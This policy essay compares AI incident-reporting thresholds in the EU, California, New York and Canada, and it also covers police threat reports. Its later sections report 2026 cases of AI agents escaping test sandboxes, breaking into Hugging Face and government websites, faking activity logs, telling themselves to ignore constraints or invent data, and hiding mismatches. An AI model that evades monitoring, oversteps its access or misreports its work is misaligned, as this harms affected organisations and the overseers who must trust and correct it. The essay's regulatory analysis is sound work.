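Scassa's *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* explains that the federal privacy commissioner's office considered the complaint conditionally resolved after OpenAI made changes, but the British Columbia and Alberta offices did not. British Columbia's office said OpenAI could carry out every recommendation and still break the province's privacy act, because the act is "fundamentally incompatible" with how large language models work. Its commissioner, Michael Harvey, has urged the province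 to reform the act.

The four commissioners acted under four different statutes. Eby's argument that a clear threshold would protect companies from privacy complaints holds only if the provincial laws permit disclosures required by the federal duty. Otherwise, a company could follow the federal rule and still have to defend its report to a provincial regulator.

The British Columbia office is also investigating OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, and the company is challenging the office's order to hand over documents. As of 25 November 2026, OIPC BC's *Newsroom* listed no findings from that investigation.

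### Safeguards and what they cost

A clause saying that companies have no duty to search is the law's strongest protection against a Charter challenge, but it also lets a company avoid reporting by choosing not to look. Parliament could forbid companies to reduce their existing monitoring, but that would impose a duty to search on every company that already monitors. It seems better to accept this gap, at least at first, and require companies to publish what they monitor so that the public can see who has stopped.

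Human review before a report is easier to justify. In the worked example above, sending every software flag to the police produced about twenty times as many reports as the stricter reviewers did. But review takes time in an emergency, and it means company staff read the private messages of thousands of people who pose no danger. The law could limit how many people see each case and make them record why they reported it or didn't.

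Deciding how much information to include in the report is harder. A company might send only the threatening messages, enough surrounding conversation to understand them, and whatever the police need to find the person. This protects the rest of the user's history, but leaving out too much can make fiction look like a plan. In the Florida and Brazil cases, investigators didn't receive ChatGPT's replies, which could have helped them judge the threats. For a less urgent threat, the company could leave out the user's name and preserve the account while the police sought legal authority to identify the user. Bill C-22 would make that authority easier to get, but the process would still take time, so the company should include the name when somebody may be about to die.

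The police may want to use a report for something other than its original purpose. A strict rule could let them use it only to prevent serious violence and make them delete it after a fixed period if they found no danger. That rule might have blocked the stalking conviction in Florida, and most people would probably consider that conviction a good result. Parliament could allow the police to use reports for other serious offences against people, but not for minor drug offences that a user mentions in passing. Deletion also has a drawback, because a second worrying report means more to an officer who can still see the first. A Canadian limit might also do little if a company sent its report to the FBI, which wouldn't be bound by it.

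Stored reports could also be leaked or snooped on. In February 2026, OIPC BC announced that 36 healthcare workers were responsible for 71 snooping incidents after the tragedy at Vancouver's 2025 Lapu Lapu Day festival. In November it began investigating a breach at Crime Stoppers, which collects tips about crime. A file on people whom AI companies consider dangerous would be at least as tempting, so the police would need to restrict access and log every search.

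Users should normally be told about a report only after a delay, because immediate notice could warn an attacker or endanger someone named in the messages. But an innocent person who is never told can't correct a mistake or complain about it. One compromise is to require a letter after 90 days unless a judge agrees to a longer delay. The letter would upset some people and might make a few angry with the company or the police, but it would give users something close to the right they have under PIPEDA's emergency exception.

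Companies will want protection from lawsuits over reports made in good faith, as they have under Canada's law on child sexual abuse material. Without it, a cautious company might delay an urgent report while its lawyers debated the risk. But people who are wrongly reported might face armed officers at the door and have no claim against the company. Complete immunity would also give companies little reason to avoid overreporting. Parliament could therefore protect a company only if a trained person had reviewed the case and recorded honest reasons for the report, and could deny protection if the company had been grossly careless.

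An independent audit would show whether the other safeguards were working. The auditor should read a random sample of reports and a sample of cases that reviewers decided not to report, because mistakes in the second group can be fatal and would otherwise almost never be noticed. This would cost money and expose private conversations to more people, though the company could remove names first. The auditor would also need clear legal power to obtain the records, as OpenAI's challenge to the British Columbia order suggests.

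## Setting the threshold for reporting failures of AI systems

System incident reports raise fewer privacy problems than threat reports, but their threshold is harder to write. Courts have long experience with threats of violence but almost none with AI models that deceive their developers or escape a test environment. The European Union, California and New York have each set a threshold, but these thresholds differ so much that a developer might have to report an event to the EU within days and not to either state.

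### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a *serious incident*, defined on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. Article 3 of the Act lists these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

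The word "indirectly" widens the reporting duty a lot. Suppose a system that reads medical scans misses a tumour, and a doctor trusts the result and sends the patient home. The incident still counts if the patient's health suffers seriously, even though the harm came through the doctor's decision. An incident that breaches fundamental rights doesn't have to injure anyone to count, so a recruitment tool that illegally rejects older applicants could also qualify.

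Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, which are mostly AI products for sensitive areas such as recruitment, lending, policing and medicine. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report to the market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products are safe. It must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death, which the provider must report once it suspects a causal link.

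The deadline for reporting a power cut is shorter than the one for a death, probably because a failing grid can get worse by the hour and bring down other services. The authority therefore has more to gain from hearing early. Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Otherwise, a company could destroy the evidence by fixing the fault.

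Article 73's incident-reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't bind anyone yet because it covers only high-risk systems. In July the European Union amended the Act to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The amendment doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but no system can legally be high-risk until those rules start. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed rules when negotiators reached the deal in May.

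Some systems may stay outside the duty for much longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The amendment also changes who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority. Exceptions include AI for critical infrastructure and some systems that banks or police forces provide. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable rule in the Act. National penalties for a missed report depend on each country's law.

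The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 includes practical examples and a reporting template (*AI Act*, 2025). It is also meant to limit duplicate reports. For example, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, banks already report major computer failures under another EU law, so they would need to file a separate AI Act report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

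### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already binds companies such as OpenAI. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Developers must give the AI Office relevant information about serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

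"Undue delay" doesn't give a number of days. The numbers are in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission. Companies can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set four deadlines for the first report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
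- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model copying its own weights out
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for infrastructure disruption.

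The five-day category goes further than the Act, because Article 3 doesn't mention stolen or escaped models. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a theft of weights isn't a serious incident until somebody uses the model to do harm. If a signatory misses a deadline, it has broken only a voluntary commitment, so the Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue".

The boundaries of the duty are also unclear. Article 3 defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI *system*, such as ChatGPT, while Article 55 regulates the underlying *model*. The Code addresses this mismatch by making the model's involvement the test. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open, and the Commission's draft guidance covers only high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission published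 a reporting template for the most capable models. Its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, so it shows what a report should contain but gives little guidance on when a developer must file one.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California chose a narrower set of events. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

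- someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

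"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

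The cause of an injury can therefore matter more than the number of victims. One injured person is enough if the developer had lost control of the model. But suppose a chatbot gives out a wrong drug dose and 60 people die after following the advice. No one stole the model or lost control of it, and a wrong answer isn't one of the three behaviours, so California's law probably doesn't require a report. A developer that had signed the EU's Code would have ten days to report the same deaths. (SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a determined lawyer might find a way to include them.)

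If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule is weaker than it looks, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already happened. If thieves copied a model's weights and the developer learned that they planned to use the model to build a biological weapon the following month, the law wouldn't require a report within 24 hours or 15 days, because nobody had yet been hurt. Any sensible developer would call the police anyway, but the law should require it.

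### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word and uses the same size limits and 24-hour rule. It therefore has the same problem with stolen weights.

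The main differences are the ordinary deadline and what starts it. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it did. Developers report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

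The table sets out the main terms of each law.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Certainty | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little or no effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | Reasonable likelihood that the system caused it; suspicion for a death | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Set by national law; 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Office |
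| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Reasonable suspicion, under the Code | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
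| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer loses control of a model on 1 March and somebody dies, but the danger is then over. By 3 March the staff have enough facts to believe that the model was responsible, and on 24 March an internal investigation confirms it. Under New York's rule, the developer must report by 6 March. Under the EU's Code, the deadline is 13 March, because the developer has ten days to report a death. In California, the deadline could be 18 March if "discovered" means that the staff had good reason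 to believe the incident had happened, or 8 April if it means that they had confirmed it. Under the second reading, a company could delay its report by investigating slowly.

A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, which would remove this ambiguity. But a developer that took three weeks to notice an incident would then be in breach. New York's wording seems better than either, because a company can't extend the deadline by refusing to draw a conclusion and doesn't have to report what it had no way of knowing.

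The penalties differ much more than the deadlines. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3% penalty would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Both states limit these penalties to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but neither law sets a civil penalty if they don't.

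### Federal law and other countries

American federal law could still displace both state laws. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) reported in February that President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to find and challenge state AI laws that may breach the constitution by regulating interstate commerce or restricting free speech. The order also seeks to cut federal broadband funding to pressure states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court to strike it down. A duty to send confidential incident reports to a state office seems harder to attack on free speech grounds than a duty to publish, but a court might disagree.

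California and New York can each recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then follow that instead of the state's rules. New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of each report. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. As AI companies do more work for the military and intelligence agencies, that exception could cover some of the most serious incidents.

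China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI instead use illegality as the threshold for reporting. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The same article requires the provider to report users who use the service for illegal activities, so it covers both system incidents and a version of threat reporting. Because China bans a great deal of political speech, this threshold covers much that isn't dangerous. China also has separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, with deadlines as short as one hour for operators of critical infrastructure.

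South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose models exceed a set amount of training compute to assess risks, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can then see whether a company has a process for handling incidents, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for reporting a particular incident.

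### Two Canadian tests from other fields

Canada has no general duty to report AI failures. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have created one, lapsed in January 2025. But drafters can borrow from two Canadian reporting tests from other fields.

Under PIPEDA, a company must report a data breach to the Privacy Commissioner, and tell the people affected, if it is reasonable to believe that the breach creates a "real risk of significant harm" to an individual. Significant harm includes bodily harm, humiliation, financial loss and identity theft. To assess the risk, the company must consider how sensitive the information is and how likely somebody is to misuse it. If the breach meets the test, the company must report it "as soon as feasible".

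This test covers three of the four parts of a threshold. "Significant harm" sets the gravity, "real risk" the likelihood and "reasonable to believe" the certainty. It doesn't require the harm to be near, which makes sense for stolen data and stolen model weights because a thief may wait years before using them. A Canadian rule for AI could keep the phrase and replace the two factors with others, such as how capable the model is and whether the developer still controls every copy.

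PIPEDA also requires companies to keep a record of every breach for two years, including those too minor to report, and to give the records to the Commissioner on request. These records make it riskier for a company to decide that nothing is serious enough to report, because the Commissioner can later see what it knew at the time. However, the fine for knowingly failing to report is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a large AI developer.

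The other model is in Bill C-8, which the federal government introduced in June 2025 to revive a cybersecurity bill that had lapsed that January. It contains rules for companies that run vital services, including banks, telecommunications networks, pipelines, power lines, nuclear plants and transport. As introduced, it requires designated operators to report a cybersecurity incident to the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, by a deadline that regulations will set at 72 hours or less. They must then notify their own regulator. The maximum penalty for a company is $15 million per violation. The duty doesn't bind anyone until the federal cabinet names the classes of operators it covers.

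Bill C-8 sets a very low threshold. An incident counts if it interferes, *or may interfere*, with the continuity or security of a vital service or with the computer systems behind it, so near misses are included. The definition doesn't require a hostile attacker, so an AI agent that accidentally disabled a pipeline's control system would probably qualify. The pipeline company would report that incident, but the agent's developer would have no duty under the bill to report anything, even if it knew of the same fault at five other companies.

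A threshold this low can work because the duty covers relatively few operators and a narrow set of systems. It would be far less workable if the duty covered every business that uses a chatbot.

### Waiting for harm or reporting a risk

New York's legislature originally wanted developers to report some risks before anyone was hurt. Its 2025 bill defined a safety incident as a known case of critical harm or an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). It listed events such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

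In a memorandum accompanying the bill, Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then agreed to use California's definitions. The objection has some merit, since "increased risk" could describe almost any bug in a powerful model, and the original fines went up to $30 million. But the final wording dropped the clear cases along with the vague ones. Theft of a model's weights, for example, is unambiguous, but New York requires a report only if it leads to death or injury.

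Theft of model weights is perhaps the strongest case for reporting a risk. The developer can't recall a stolen copy or switch it off, so the best time to warn others is before anyone uses it. Such thefts should also be rare enough that a regulator can read every report. The EU's Code rightly sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting rules, and the wider one includes a theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

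Requiring reports only after harm occurs has advantages in less clear-cut cases. A death is easy to verify, and a court can decide fairly easily whether a company knew of it. A rule based on risk relies on the developer to judge how dangerous its own model is, and the developer has obvious reasons to judge that danger low. A regulator can also reasonably wait and learn from the first few cases of a harm that happens often and affects one person at a time, such as a biased hiring decision, but not of a harm that kills thousands of people the first time it happens.

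### A list of events or a general test

With a list of reportable events, a company's lawyers know what to look for, and an outsider can check whether a listed event happened. The lack of a list may be one reason the largest platforms have filed so few reports in Germany under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act. An AI developer that must decide for itself whether a failure is "significant" can stay silent even more easily than a platform, because people outside the company may not know about the failure.

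A list can cover only the failures its drafters foresee. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since then. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers. Nobody has the job of reviewing the four kinds of incident on the list. New York's office can add reporting requirements through regulations, so it could respond to a new type of failure without waiting for the legislature.

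A Canadian law could use both methods. It could list a few events that a developer must always report, such as the theft of model weights, a death that the model probably helped to cause, or a model gaining access to outside computers without authorisation. For everything else, it could apply the data-breach test, with the factors written out. The list would require developers to report known dangers even if they wanted to play them down, and the general test would at least give a regulator grounds to act if a developer concealed an incident of a kind nobody had anticipated.

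### Which developers the duty covers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act identify frontier developers by how much computing power they use for training. A company can work out this amount before training begins. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes, it must consider, among other things, whether companies can do so. The amount includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

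But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss models it would once have covered. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. The threshold can also miss companies that modify somebody else's model. A small company that removes the safeguards from a freely available frontier model isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't used anything like $10^{26}$ operations itself. The original developer has to report a resulting incident, but only if it finds out about it.

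The EU's high-risk rules avoid this problem because they depend on what a system is for. A ten-person company that makes software for ranking job applicants will have to report serious incidents, whatever its computing budget. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the EU also needed Article 55.

Canada has less reason to exempt small developers from a reporting duty than from other rules. Safety plans and audits can cost a small company a lot every year, but a company has to file a report only if it has a serious incident. The main cost of a reporting duty is detecting and recording incidents. Parliament could therefore require every developer to report the most serious events, such as deaths, and require only the largest to report risks and near misses.

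### Near misses and internal use

AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often to write code or do research. A failure at that stage can be as dangerous as one after release, and the public is much less likely to hear of it. SB 53 clearly covers internal use. Its reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The RAISE Act has similar provisions.

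The EU's position is less certain because the AI Act mainly regulates models and systems that companies place on the market. A model that a company only tests or uses internally may fall outside Article 55. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that an incident during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations in July was reportable, but that future incidents during internal evaluations may not be. Signatories to the Code commit to reporting throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code can't extend the law.

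All these laws mostly leave out near misses. The Code calls for data on them only if they appear to be connected with a serious incident that the developer is already reporting. The fourth kind of incident in California and New York covers a model that deceives its developer without harming anyone, but not a model that escapes through an unprotected network connection without deceiving anyone.

One objection to a wider duty is the number of reports it would produce. Suppose a developer's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, and its monitoring software flags one in 10,000 because the agent tried to get around a restriction. That is 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year, from one company. Most would be trivial, such as an agent trying a blocked website and giving up. A regulator that received a separate report for each event would probably miss the few that mattered.

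PIPEDA's record-keeping rule suggests a way to handle near misses. Developers could log every near miss, send the regulator totals by type every quarter, and file a full report only when an event had got past every safeguard meant to stop it and only luck had prevented harm. If the totals rose, the regulator could ask for the logs. Companies with poor monitoring might look safest because they would detect the fewest near misses, so each company would also need to report how much of its models' activity it monitors.

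### One report or several

A short deadline forces the developer to report before it understands what happened. After 72 hours, the developer may know that a model reached an outside server but not how, or whether the model left anything there. The law therefore can't require a complete account that quickly.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each require a single report with the event's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. This is a bigger weakness in New York, where the first report will come sooner and probably contain less. New York's new office could fix this, because the RAISE Act lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

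Under the EU's Code, developers send a first report by the deadlines above, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep the records for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules set shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents by sending a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

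The 24-hour warning would suit the most dangerous AI incidents, since other developers may use the same tools and have the same fault. It needn't contain much more than what happened, which model was involved and whether the danger continues. Companies will sometimes send a warning and then find that nothing serious occurred, so a Canadian law should let them withdraw it without penalty. The law should also state, as the Commission does for its own template, that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Without these protections, a company's lawyers will want to see the complete investigation before the company sends a warning.

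## Testing the system-incident rules on the events of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into other organisations' computers several times. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running code or browsing the web. California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty for developers of the most capable models were both in force throughout, although the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaching the EU duty until 2 August. New York's law doesn't start until January 2027, but it uses California's four kinds of incident, so the results under it would probably have been the same.

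### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't yet know whose model was responsible.

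The model was OpenAI's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and searched for the answers. They got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and began breaking into Hugging Face around 10 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

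Three of California's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The breach hurt nobody and affected only computers and data, so it couldn't qualify under those three. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide this fourth kind into three elements and doubt that the breach met all of them.

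The first element is deception. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks very much like deceiving the people who monitor them.

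The second element is that the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would falsify logs or attack a real company.

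So the result depends on the third element, whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial loss and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people. But the law requires only a material increase in that risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this breach involved both. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, so it would be awkward for the company to maintain that the breach showed no material increase in risk.

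California's officials disagree. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings 16 days later, so the office may have decided without the best evidence of deception. If the breach was reportable, and the 15 days started when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, the deadline was 4 August. No SB 53 report about the breach is public. According to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack, these reports are exempt from public records requests, so OpenAI could have filed one as a precaution without outsiders knowing.

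OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch, but the date doesn't appear to be public. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its report was due by 25 July.

The AI Act itself may not have required that report, because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market, as Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The exemption could cover the research model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never intended to release. It may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI's first disclosure contrasted it with the "pre-release" model, which suggests that customers could already use it. The EU result may therefore depend on which of the two models was on the market, whereas California's rule depends on how much risk the breach revealed.

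The Commission may never have to settle the question. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude got into three organisations' systems during tests. In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could fine a company for such a failure without deciding whether it had to file an incident report.

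### The warning in May

Even a perfect report in late July would have arrived after the damage. The more useful date for testing the rules is 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission, according to OpenAI. An internal team noticed such access in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, and the tests resumed after some repairs.

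If the law had required a report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to outside computers, OpenAI would have had to file one in June under a 15-day limit, and probably sooner under New York's 72-hour limit. A regulator might not have done much with the report, since OpenAI's security staff had far more information than a short report would contain and still let the tests restart. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write the report, and someone senior would probably have had to approve it, so the warning would have been less likely to stay within one team.

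Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of those weeks. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation, which doesn't depend on OpenAI's permission as METR's did.

### Misbehaviour without measurable harm

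On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour it had found during training or evaluation over the preceding months. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026), a research model wrote itself notes to disregard its normal constraints, and another model told itself to invent missing data. One agent needed an online source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. Another left itself a reminder to hide information that didn't match.

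The hidden mismatch is the case most likely to meet California's deception test. But concealing an error in a piece of work isn't obviously an attempt to defeat the developer's monitoring, and it's weak evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely. None of these examples seems to have caused any of the harms listed in the EU's rules. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to tell either authority about them, and there is no public sign that it did so before publishing.

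OpenAI has promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. That is more than any of the laws requires for this kind of behaviour. But readers can't tell whether the six incidents were typical, or how many others the company reviewed but left out.

Two incidents in May were harder to classify. In one, agents took over a disused German-language website and used it to post about 18,000 messages to one another. In the other, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers reported that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's French-language article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September).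 Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI notified the AI Office of the German website incident. Euractiv reports that it did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that it did, and that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Regnier less specifically, as saying that the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI". Some journalists may have taken a remark about the Hugging Face report to be about the website. If the Commission published a list of the incidents it had received reports on, with dates, readers could see which account is right.

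### Government websites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted with several United States government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026, Axios) describes some of the activity revealed that week as attempts to hack sites, including government ones. Australia had just announced a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files.

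California's law treats a government site like any other, so whether the health portal incident had to be reported would again depend on deception and catastrophic risk. The EU's list might cover a similar intrusion into a European portal as a breach of fundamental rights, if the files contained patients' personal data. Neither law would cover an unsuccessful attempt. No report to California or the AI Office about any of these contacts appears to be public.

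On 30 September the AI research firm Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. A Portuguese web archive had captured 899 requests to the library's search service, including crude hacking attempts that apparently failed. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt, according to CP24's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

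The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the government's technical authority on such attacks, said on 29 September that it had no indication that government systems had been compromised. OpenAI said it had given officials an initial briefing and was reviewing reports that its models had tried to access "publicly available information" on Canadian government sites. Transluce said the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

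Neither California's law nor the EU's required a report, because the attempts seem to have failed and caused no harm. A law that covered near misses might not have produced one either, because a developer would have to report only if it knew, or had good reason to believe, that its own model was involved. No public evidence shows that OpenAI knew in June. The most important part of the threshold here is therefore how certain a developer must be. OpenAI is much better placed than Transluce to establish whether its model was involved, because it can compare the 899 requests with its own records.

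### Sorting tens of thousands of incidents

According to the unnamed sources in Mills's article, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escapes from test environments, attempts to avoid monitoring and website takeovers. Some happened in the real world, but others came from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

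A company can produce a large number this way without much danger. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test, but the task was impossible to complete without escaping. At that rate, a company that carried out 200,000 such runs would record about 3,000 attempts.

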